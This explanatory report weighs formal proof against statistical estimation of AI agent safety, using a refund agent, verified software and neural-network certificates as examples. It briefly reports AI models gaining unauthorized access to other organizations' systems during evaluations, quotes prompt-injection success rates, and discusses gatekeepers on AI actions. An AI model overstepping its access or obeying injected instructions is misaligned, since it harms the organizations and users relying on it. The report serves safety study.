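# Proof or Measurement: Can AI Agents Be Shown to Be Safe, or Can Their Failures Only Be Estimated?

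## The dispute and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as e-mail, databases, web browsers and payment systems, over many steps and often without a person approving each one. Companies and regulators want to know whether an agent is safe before it gets access to real accounts. Some researchers hold that a mathematical proof can guarantee an agent's safety, while others hold that people can only estimate how often an agent fails and how much harm its failures do.

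Suppose an online shop uses an agent to read customers' e-mail, look up orders, issue refunds and write replies. If the shop's manager asks whether the agent is safe, an engineer might answer that it can never send a refund to a card other than the one that paid, whatever e-mail arrives. That claim covers every e-mail anyone could ever write, so only a proof, or something close to one, can support it. The engineer might instead answer that wrong refunds happen about four times in every thousand e-mails and cost 30 dollars on average. This second claim is about the e-mails the shop actually receives, and the engineer can support it by running the agent on a fair sample of them and recording the wrong refunds.

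### The terms, on the refund agent

The customer-service agent in *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, does much the same job. Its written policy for a retail shop requires it to verify the customer's identity, refuse requests about anyone else's orders, and list the details of a return or exchange and get an explicit yes before changing anything. Parts of this policy come close to being a *specification*, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. For example, a program can check whether a "yes" came before the return. But the policy also forbids the agent from making up information, and no program can determine in every case whether it has.

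A *failure* is an event in which the system does something its users or the public have reason to forbid, as judged by a stated criterion. A refund to a stranger is a failure by any sensible criterion, but a curt reply is a failure only if the shop has decided to count curtness. The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per stated unit, under stated conditions, and *severity* is how much harm a failure does. An overpayment of five dollars is a mild failure, and sending one customer's home address to another is a much worse one.

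The *usage distribution* is the mix of situations the agent meets in real use. For the shop, that might be mostly late parcels, some damaged goods, a rush of returns in January and a little fraud. If the engineers test the agent only on polite, well-spelled complaints about late parcels, the failure rate they measure applies to those complaints and may not hold during the January rush.

A *formal guarantee* is a machine-checkable proof that a specification holds for every case within a stated model. For example, a proof can show that the refund tool's code rejects any amount above the recorded price, for every order. The stated model assumes that the prices in the order database are correct, so if a clerk entered a 90-dollar price as 900 dollars, the shop could lose money even though the proof is valid.

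Even "proven safe" can mean several things. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, count an agent as provably safe if somebody can build any one of these:

- a predictor, which takes an input and decides in advance whether the agent will run a dangerous program on it;
- a filter, which inspects each of the agent's requests and stops the dangerous ones;
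- a certificate, which establishes that the agent will never produce a dangerous program at all.

They argue that no such device can get every case right for agents with general computing tools, though they do not deny that people can build safe agents. Their result on filters rules out a filter that blocks all dangerous requests and no harmless ones. It does not rule out a filter that also blocks some harmless requests, and a shop might well accept such a filter.

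### A rate needs a unit and conditions

Suppose the refund agent handled 1,000 e-mails, made 20 tool calls on each, and issued four wrong refunds. Its failure rate is 0.4% per e-mail and 0.02% per tool call. If only 100 of the customers had asked for a refund, it is also 4% per refund request. All three figures are correct, and someone selling the agent would quote a different one from someone criticizing it. The literature has no standard unit either. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines a violation rate per run and a rate of human interventions per step, and asks evaluators to report their deployment assumptions with the numbers.

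The denominator matters just as much when the failures are serious. In 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to another organization's production systems, or about one per 47,000 runs. Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Including runs in sealed environments would have lowered the rate without making Claude any safer. All three incidents involved one outside partner's evaluation environment, so counting only that partner's runs would presumably give a higher rate.

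An attack's success rate is usually measured over either one attempt or several. In a *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an e-mail to the shop. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces results for two models on one benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The models would look similar if Opus 5's 15-attempt rate were compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate, which was 3.1%.

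Readers also can't simply convert between the success rate for one attempt and the rate for 15. If every attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 15 would succeed is 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%. The measured 20.0% is roughly half that, probably because some test scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one mostly fail.

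Attack success rates also depend on the test conditions, so a model has no single rate. According to VentureBeat's report on the system card Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A later VentureBeat comparison of four developers found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of surface, OpenAI had published a single score for one, and Google had published none. Buyers therefore cannot use these figures to rank the companies.

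Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, go further and tie any safety score to a full configuration: the model, the method that picks each next word from the model's probabilities, the prompt, the tools and environment, and the judge that decides what counts as unsafe. The word-picking method matters because if the shop tests its agent by always picking the most probable word and then deploys it with random sampling, customers will see behaviour that never appeared in the test.

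The judge can be wrong too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, because earlier work had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Measured safety improved for almost every agent on the cleaned set, even though the agents themselves were unchanged.

### The "only estimate" thesis in six premises

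People who say we can only estimate an agent's safety seldom write out the whole argument. The six premises below are this report's reconstruction, and no single author has put the argument in this form.

1. A proof covers only a stated property in a stated model.
2. Nobody can write an adequate specification and world model for a general-purpose agent. (A *world model* is a mathematical description of the environment in which the agent's actions have effects.)
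3. Proved limits on an agent's actions still leave harmful acts within those limits.
4. Trials can yield estimates of failure rates.
5. This holds, with qualifications, when attackers choose the inputs.
6. A decision about using an agent needs severity as well as frequency.

The conclusion is that the safety of a general-purpose agent has to be stated as estimated failure rates, each with the severity of the failure, and that no proof can replace these estimates. Premises 1 to 3 support the claim that proof is not enough, and premises 4 to 6 support the claim that estimation is. If premise 4 or 5 were false, nobody would know how safe the agent was, because proof would still not be enough.

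Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, since it follows from what a proof is. The open question is how far the properties people can prove today are from the ones they care about. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) says that formal verification of neural networks deals with the robustness of individual networks, whereas a bank wants to know that its agent never approves a loan above the applicant's debt-to-income threshold.

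The argument depends most on premise 2, which is ambiguous. "Nobody can" might mean that nobody has managed it so far or that nobody ever will, which is much harder to defend. The word "only" in the thesis requires the stronger reading, but there is certainly evidence for the weaker one. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance* also points out that model checking, a technique that explores every state a system can reach, assumes well-defined rules for moving from one state to the next, and agents built on language models lack them. Researchers working on "guaranteed safe AI" are in effect betting that premise 2 is false. Critics reply, as in *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, that the proposed guarantees assume an adequate world model from the start.

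For premise 3, suppose the shop has a *policy checker*, a program outside the agent that allows or blocks each tool call according to fixed rules. It allows only refunds that go to the original card and don't exceed the price of the order. The agent can still refund a customer who lied about a broken vase, and can do so a thousand times. How much this matters depends on how tight the limits are. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation when Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on airline customer service, and a checker with access to the right prices could presumably catch some of those. If the remaining harm cannot exceed 50 dollars a day, the shop may not care to estimate anything. So premise 3 is true of nearly any useful agent, but how much it strengthens the case for estimation varies considerably between agents.

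The same definition supports premise 4 and causes trouble for premise 5. One of the relaxed notions of safety that Franco and Gershenson discuss starts from a probability distribution over inputs. An agent is (ε, h)-safe if the chance of drawing an input that leads to a dangerous request within h steps is below ε. For the refund agent, ε might be one in ten thousand and the inputs might be next month's e-mail. Franco and Gershenson add that the measure is useless against a malicious actor. A fraudster looks for an e-mail that works instead of drawing one at random. Defenders of premise 5 therefore have to replace failures per e-mail with successes per attack by somebody with a stated *attack budget* of attempts, time, money and access. The most doubtful step in the estimators' argument is the assumption that the shop can learn anything about next year's fraudsters from such a rate.

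Premise 6 is easier to show with arithmetic. Four wrong refunds per thousand e-mails, at 30 dollars per refund, cost the shop an average of 12 cents per e-mail. Suppose the agent also leaks the customer database once in 100,000 e-mails, at a cost of two million dollars. That failure is 400 times rarer, but it costs an average of 20 dollars per e-mail.

### The same dispute before AI agents

Engineers had this argument about ordinary software decades ago. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, described two extreme positions on how to assess critical programs, such as those that shut down a nuclear plant or help fly an aircraft, before anyone relies on them.

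The "statistical" position requires the assessor to run the software in a test environment that reproduces operational use, record how often it fails, if at all, and infer a failure rate. Design documents and good development habits cannot substitute for this. The "perfectionist" position requires convincing grounds to believe that the program has no defects, or at least no dangerous ones. The evidence is sound development practice, reviews and inspections of documents, systematic testing and formal proof. Both positions use testing, but a statistician treats a test run as a sample, while a perfectionist uses it to look for bugs. Short of exhaustive testing, looking for bugs this way cannot prove that a program is free of faults, as Bertolino and Strigini had noted in an earlier paper.

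Bertolino and Strigini then put both positions into one formula. Let p be the probability that the program is perfect, f its failure rate per execution if it is not, and T the number of executions it must survive. Treating the executions as independent, the probability of no failure at all is

S(T) = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^T

As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not. For a nuclear protection system that has to act twice a year for 30 years, T is 60, and a failure rate of one in a thousand still gives a 94% chance of no failures. For a flight-critical system on 400 airliners over 30 years, T is 3.6 million flights. Even a rate of one failure in ten million flights, far lower than anyone could readily demonstrate by testing, gives only about a 70% chance of no failures. A justified 90% belief that the program is perfect would guarantee at least a 90% chance, however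 long the fleet flies.

By the same formula, a refund agent that handles 10,000 e-mails a day and fails on one in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of getting through a day without failure and almost no chance of getting through a month. Long service therefore favours the perfectionist, provided that p is not negligible. Bertolino and Strigini thought a high p plausible when the program is extremely simple, such as one comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, or when the claim concerns only specific kinds of failure that a proof or rigorous checking has excluded. A language model with billions of learned parameters is not simple, and "never issues a wrong refund" is not a narrow claim. The policy checker's rule that no refund exceeds the recorded price could meet both conditions.

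The statistician has to trust that the test inputs resemble real use, which is hard to judge. The perfectionist has to trust p, which needs its own evidence about how often programs that went through the same proofs and reviews turned out to be faulty. Bertolino and Strigini complained that hardly anyone collected such statistics. They also warned perfectionists against skipping realistic tests, and cited the guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket, which went into service with a defect that was certain to destroy the mission and that one realistic test would have exposed. They advised combining both kinds of evidence, as engineers now do in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

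Most later work has looked for a position between proof and measurement. Rushby (2014) proposed using confidence that software is free of faults to derive a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. For robots and other AI systems with bodies, *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) places "provable probabilistic safety" between evaluation in simulation and proof for all possible scenarios.

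The old dispute continues. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, posted to an engineers' mailing list, Chambers (2025) rejected safety claims based on operating experience, arguing that every changed line of code or network parameter invalidates the record. This is too strong as a general rule, since a small change need not alter the failure rate much. But the argument has some force for the refund agent. Its supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year, and after each replacement the shop has to show again that its old test results still apply. A proof about the policy checker's refund limit still holds after a replacement, because it doesn't depend on the model.

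## What a formal proof establishes about software and neural networks

The shop's policy checker is a short, ordinary program, and computer scientists have been proving properties of ordinary programs since the 1960s. This requires a specification, a model of the machine that will run the program, a proof, and a program that checks the proof. According to premise 1, the result covers only a stated property in a stated model. Even a two-line function shows how much the result depends on what the engineer states.

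### A proof about a bank balance

Suppose a bank's software has a function that takes an account balance and a requested withdrawal, both in whole cents, and returns the new balance:

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount <= balance, return balance - amount
    otherwise, return balance
```

The bank never wants a negative balance, so the specification requires that, for every balance of zero or more and every amount, the function returns zero or more.

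The engineer then has to define what "<=" and "-" mean. In the simplest model of the machine, balances and amounts are ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit.

The proof has two cases. If the amount is no larger than the balance, the function returns the balance minus the amount, which is zero or more. If the amount is larger, the function returns the old balance, which was already zero or more. Every input falls under one of these cases, so the engineer knows that the specification holds for infinitely many withdrawals without running the function.

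A proof about a real program can involve thousands of cases, and people make mistakes. The engineer therefore writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, and a small part of the proof checker, called the kernel, verifies every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's kernel starts from basic logical axioms and checks the proof for gaps. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proof-writing an ideal use of language models, because the checker rejects any nonsense they produce and they have to try again.

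The theorem about the bank function is valid, but it assumes that numbers never overflow, so the function can still return a negative balance when it runs. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. If the balance is 10 cents and the amount is −2,147,483,640, the computer subtracts the amount because it is smaller than the balance. The correct result, 2,147,483,650, does not fit in 32 bits, and the stored value typically wraps round to −2,147,483,646. An engineer who starts from a 32-bit model will find that the proof fails at this subtraction, and can fix the function by making it refuse negative amounts.

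The specification is also too weak. A function that always returns zero would empty every account in the bank, yet it satisfies the specification because zero isn't negative. The engineer has to add that a permitted withdrawal lowers the balance by exactly the amount requested and that a refused one leaves it unchanged. The full specification is then about as long as the function. For large programs, engineers usually choose a few properties worth the effort of proving, and the proof doesn't cover the rest.

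### From seL4 to 123 libraries

Proofs of this kind used to be extremely expensive. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can reach. According to Kleppmann, as of 2009 its 8,700 lines of C had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify, or half a working day and 23 lines of proof per line of code. At that rate, a million-line program would take about 2,300 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) names CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, as another landmark. Kleppmann points out that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs would.

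In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, reported a large drop in this cost. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test calls one entry point of a library, such as the function that opens an image, with huge numbers of generated inputs and reports any crash. Each test already contains an informal specification, which is that the program should not crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the team turned these specifications into precise properties of the compiled programs, Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's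 kernel checked them.

Claude proved for 239 entry points that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error (such as writing outside its memory) or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers put in the code). The work took a few weeks. A file of 64 million bytes has 256^64,000,000 possible contents, a number with about 154 million digits. No fuzzer will ever try them all, so the proofs establish something that testing could not.

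Accounts of the proofs' length differ. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the figure in its title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines. Nobody will read proofs of either length, but nobody needs to as long as the kernel is sound and people have carefully read the specifications and the model of the machine.

A proof about compiled code, unlike one about source code, doesn't assume that the compiler translated the program correctly. The compiled code in this case was for RISC-V, however, and most laptops and servers have x86 or Arm processors. Compiling the same library for those processors produces different instructions, to which the theorem does not automatically apply.

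Several of the bugs found along the way had survived years of fuzzing. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, from the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, lists a counter that could drop below its minimum during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory, as well as a flaw in libexpat, a popular XML parser. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers usually use much smaller inputs, so they were unlikely to find it. Claude patched bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs, but users of those libraries benefit only once they install the repaired version.

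Anthropic doesn't claim that the libraries are free of bugs. Each proof covers only its own entry point and assumes a single-threaded program, a modelled version of Linux and a fixed memory budget. The proofs don't cover bugs that appear only when two threads use a library at once. The team also could not prove some targets, and it is publishing the specifications for those. The figure of 239 counts only successes, so it is a poor guide to how often an attempt succeeds.

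A program can also exit normally with the wrong answer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports on a later Anthropic experiment with such *logic bugs*, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often an unwritten one. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of older software containing 21 known logic bugs. From the code alone, the model found 8 by attempting informal proofs of correctness and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers also supplied the rule each bug violated, the model found all 21 with informal proofs and 20 with code review. On this small sample, the model's main difficulty was working out what the program was supposed to do.

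### How verified software has failed

CompCert's record is the most instructive because outsiders tested it so persistently. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and two colleagues published the results of testing eleven compilers on randomly generated C programs, having reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. They found a few bugs in CompCert too. Some were in its front end, which the proof did not cover at the time. Another came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of numbers inside an instruction, much as the school-arithmetic model left out overflow in the bank function. In about six years of processor time, they found no bugs in CompCert's verified middle part, though they found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested.

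Researchers had proved that the "four-way handshake" in Wi-Fi's WPA2 protocol, in which a device and a router agree on an encryption key, keeps the key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could replay one message of the handshake and make the device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset the counters that protect the encryption and let the attacker decrypt traffic. The key remained secret throughout, so the attack did not contradict the proof, whose specification left out the installation of keys.

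Proofs about software also assume that the hardware behaves as described. The Meltdown attack, disclosed in January 2018, let ordinary programs read the operating system's memory on many Intel processors, although the official description of the instructions forbids it. Proofs about hardware can reduce this problem. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes a proof that a small processor design performs the same memory operations as its specification for any stream of instructions. That proof covers only the design, so it would not catch a manufacturing fault. lowRISC advises against relying on any single verification technique.

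The proof checker could also be wrong, though this seems the smallest worry. Hindustan Times notes that Lean has had bugs, and Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions, without details, one in summer 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The remedy is to use several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to all have the same bug. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher published a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that two independently written checkers accepted it. Both checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

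Mathematicians can agree on whether a formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, because the hypothesis is short and more than 160 years old. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that software is messier than mathematics, and that someone has to write down how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it. If an AI system writes the specification too, a person still has to check whether it is the right one. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had Claude Code write specifications for a set of benchmark problems. They judged 98.8% of the specifications arguably valid, but the benchmark's own check accepted only 81.3%.

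Such errors can be hard to see. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an expert who had Claude Code formalize a paper he had co-written on concurrent programs. He trusted the theorems because Lean had checked them, but more than 60% of the code consisted of definitions, and Lean can't check whether a definition matches what its author meant. In rare cases, Claude Code got a concept wrong and wrote the mistake into the code without triggering an error message. These mistakes took so long to undo that he thought the project would probably have gone faster by hand.

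The formal version of a program that Claude proves something about may also differ from the program itself. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They work for a company that sells verification, and they call this an excellent way to find bugs. But they deny that it shows the code is correct, because Claude wrote its own formal version of the code, and a proof about that version applies to the code only if the two match.

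Premise 1 therefore holds, but it supports the estimators' case less than they might hope. Verified software has failed in the parts its proofs left out, and the proved parts have a very good record. The shop would benefit from a proof about its policy checker, but the checker is the simple part of the system, and the agent's decisions come from a neural network.

### Certificates for neural networks

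A neural network is also a program, and in one sense a simple one. It multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, adds the results and repeats this over many layers. But engineers lack a specification for what it should do. For example, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels are pictures of a cat. Researchers therefore prove a more modest property, usually *robustness*. A robustness certificate for a particular image guarantees that the network gives the same label to every image within a given distance of it. This matters because attackers can often change an image classifier's answer with alterations too small for a person to notice.

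The standard method is *bound propagation*. Instead of a single input, the verifier pushes a whole range of inputs through the network and works out how low and how high each intermediate value could go. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1.0 and x₂ = 0.5, which first computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and then the score y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5. A positive score means "approve". At the original input both h₁ and h₂ equal 0.5, so y is 0.5 and the network approves.

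If each input can move by up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is lowest when h₁ is at its minimum and h₂ at its maximum, which gives 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.1. This is still positive, so the verifier has proved that no change of this size can turn the approval into a refusal.

If the inputs may move by 0.2, h₁ and h₂ range from 0.1 to 0.9 and the lower bound on y falls to −0.3. The verifier can no longer certify the approval, although the approval is safe. Over this range y equals 1.5 − 2x₂, and since x₂ is at most 0.7, y never falls below 0.1. The verifier's bound is lower because the method does not account for h₁ and h₂ depending on the same inputs, which prevents them from reaching opposite extremes together. In a deep network this looseness grows from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

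Better verifiers keep formulas in terms of the inputs instead of only ranges. When the value inside a "max(0, …)" could be positive or negative, they can split the problem into two cases and bound each separately. Splitting eventually finds the exact answer, but 50 units with undecided signs can produce 2^50 combinations, about a quadrillion. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so probably no method is fast on all of them.

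Researchers compare their verification tools every year in the Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. One of its long-standing benchmarks is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with about 13,000 parameters (the stored numbers that the network multiplies and adds). The image classifier VGG-16, one of the largest networks in recent rounds, has about 138 million. In some of its tasks, only a few of the 150,528 input values may change. Meta's open language model Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as VGG-16. An agent also runs its model once for every word or word fragment it writes, and each output becomes part of the next input, whereas the classifier runs once per image.

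A network can be hard to verify because of its size, but also because no one has specified what it should do. An ACAS Xu network has just five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both speeds, so engineers could write specifications about flying, such as which advice the network may give when the other aircraft is far away. No one has written equivalent specifications for handling customer e-mails. A proof about a network also depends on its model of the machine. In 2021 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs that fooled networks a verifier had declared robust, because the verifier's model used exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results.

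Some proofs about very large models establish which model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that does this, tested on the same Llama 4 Maverick. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds. The proof is valid even if the reply is false or dangerous. It could still help people who estimate failure rates, because a rate measured on one model is worthless if the company quietly serves another, and FlashProve could show that it doesn't. Anthropic warns that the system's paper, formal protocol and running code may not fully agree.

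### Randomized smoothing

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proposed a different kind of certificate, which works for networks too large for bound propagation because it uses only their outputs. Their method, *randomized smoothing*, makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The "smoothed" classifier returns the most common label.

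Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a lower bound, greater than one half, on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label. Cohen and his co-authors proved that no change to the original image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. With noise of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0.99 on the top label, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16.

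The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the image after an attacker has shifted it by a distance d. If the top label had probability p before the shift and the noise has standard deviation σ, the label keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) for any network. With σ = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 can lower the probability from 99% to 91%, and a shift of 1.0 can lower it to 63%. Beyond a shift of about 1.16, it can fall below 50% and another label could win.

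A radius of 1.16 is small. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. In an image with 150,528 values, changing each one by 0.003 produces a distance of about 1.16, and nobody would see the difference. A sticker on a road sign would change the image by far more than that.

This certificate also depends on a measurement. Nobody can calculate p for a large network, so the engineer estimates it from the noisy copies. If the true probability were below 0.99, 688 copies would all get the same label less than once in a thousand times. An engineer who sees that result can therefore use 0.99 as a lower bound with 99.9% confidence, and the certificate holds with the same confidence. Someone who certifies 10,000 images this way should expect up to about ten false certificates. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the bound on p rises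 to 0.99993 and the radius to 1.9, so using 145 times as many copies increases the radius by only about 64%.

Both proof and estimation are needed here, since a theorem converts p into a radius, but p itself has to be estimated from a trial. The trial is unusually trustworthy because the engineer generates the noise and therefore knows exactly which distribution the samples come from, whereas the shop can never know the distribution of next month's e-mail.

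### Stable outputs and harmful actions

If researchers managed to certify the refund agent's language model in this way, the certificate would show that small changes to an e-mail don't change the agent's decision, but not that the decision was right. A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still be robust, because it can make the same mistake after every small change to the image.

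It is also unclear what counts as a small change to text. Changing 50 dollars to 500 in a customer's e-mail adds only one character, but the agent ought to respond differently. A polite paraphrase may change every word and should make no difference to the response. The same problem applies to the agent's output, where one wrong digit in an account number can send the money to the wrong person.

Harm also depends on facts outside the network. To prove an action harmless, engineers would need a model of its effects in the world, which a robustness certificate does not include. Suppose an e-mail from a customer's address asks for a 50-dollar refund in store credit, and the agent approves it. The approval is harmless if the customer wrote the e-mail, but if a thief has taken over the account and sent the same words, the shop has paid the thief. The certificate is equally valid in both cases.

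## Whether a whole AI system could be proved safe

Proving that a refund is harmless would first require describing customers, thieves and banks about as precisely as engineers describe a processor. According to premise 2, nobody can write such a description for a general-purpose agent. Several well-known AI researchers think people should try, and have described how AI systems might come with proofs about their effects on the world.

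In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably meets requirements written by humans. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They call this approach the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. In their view, people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define "guardrails" on what may happen. Nobody would need to understand the AI's inner workings, because the AI would have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and a proof checker could verify the proof.

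*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a general framework. Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper defines a "guaranteed safe" system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

### What the three parts must deliver

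The world model has to predict how a given output from the AI would affect the world. Without one, engineers can prove facts about inputs and outputs but not about outcomes, such as whether a refund goes to a thief. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect that is relevant to the specification, and to be conservative where it can't be exact.

The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. It includes a tolerable level of risk, which under this proposal society would ideally choose by collective deliberation. The verifier then has to show, in a form that others can audit, that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves as modeled.

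Dalrymple and colleagues grade the rigor of each part on a separate scale. A higher level would give more safety if it could be built.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against models people have made | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
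| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties | Tests that fill a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they follow from physical laws | Formal logic with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same attacks, with access to internal states |
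| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Level 6 sampling, aimed first at the likeliest problems |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

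Only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 give what Dalrymple and colleagues call strong guarantees. Most safety testing of language models would fall between levels 1 and 5. A company policy that one language model uses to judge another is a level 2 specification. A system can also mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest level 5 rigour for sensors, for example, but consider it unattainable for social phenomena.

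### A chemical reactor, worked through

Suppose an AI controls a chemical reactor that gives off heat, and the plant will be damaged if the temperature ever exceeds 150 °C. Once a minute the AI sets the heating and cooling, which changes the temperature by an amount u between −5 and +5 degrees. Impurities and weather add an unknown disturbance w, which the engineers believe is never more than 2 degrees either way. Their world model is then

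next temperature = T + u + w

where T is the current temperature. The specification is that the temperature never exceeds 150. As the verifier, the engineers install a *gatekeeper*, a small program that allows the AI's chosen setting only if T + u + 2 ≤ 150, and otherwise applies full cooling. At 146 degrees, for example, the AI may raise the temperature by 2 degrees but not by 3.

The reactor starts at or below 150 degrees. If the gatekeeper allows a setting, the temperature after one minute is at most 150, because the gatekeeper's check already includes the worst disturbance. If it refuses the setting, full cooling leads to at most 150 − 5 + 2 = 147. So the reactor is still at or below 150 degrees after one minute, and by the same argument after every later minute.

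Omohundro accepts that verifying the inside of a large language model is unlikely to be practical, so he and Tegmark put a gatekeeper between the network and the world. The proof would then hold equally well if the AI were a neural network with billions of parameters, or even hostile.

All three parts can still fail. Suppose limescale builds up in the cooling pipes until full cooling lowers the temperature by only 1 degree. The reactor can then go from 150 degrees to 151, even though the proof is still valid for a reactor with clean pipes. The model also describes the temperature only at one-minute intervals, so it would miss a brief spike between two readings.

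The specification fails if the AI keeps the reactor cool by venting poisonous gas over the nearest town. The engineers can add a rule against that, but they would still have to anticipate other ways the AI could cause harm. A rule against harming anyone would cover them all, but it would require formal definitions of harm and of causing something. Dalrymple and colleagues cite proposals for both but admit that neither is easy to formalize. They also warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal operation can stop doing so once a capable AI optimizes for it.

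Finally, the verifier could contain a bug, like the bank function that overflowed. Even a correct verifier could be useless if its model is too cautious. If the engineers doubt their figure for the disturbance, they can make the proof more trustworthy by raising the figure to 4 degrees. The proof still works, but at 146 degrees the AI would no longer be allowed to raise the temperature at all. If they raise the figure to 6, even full cooling from 150 degrees could lead to 151, so no controller can satisfy the specification.

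### Where the numbers come from

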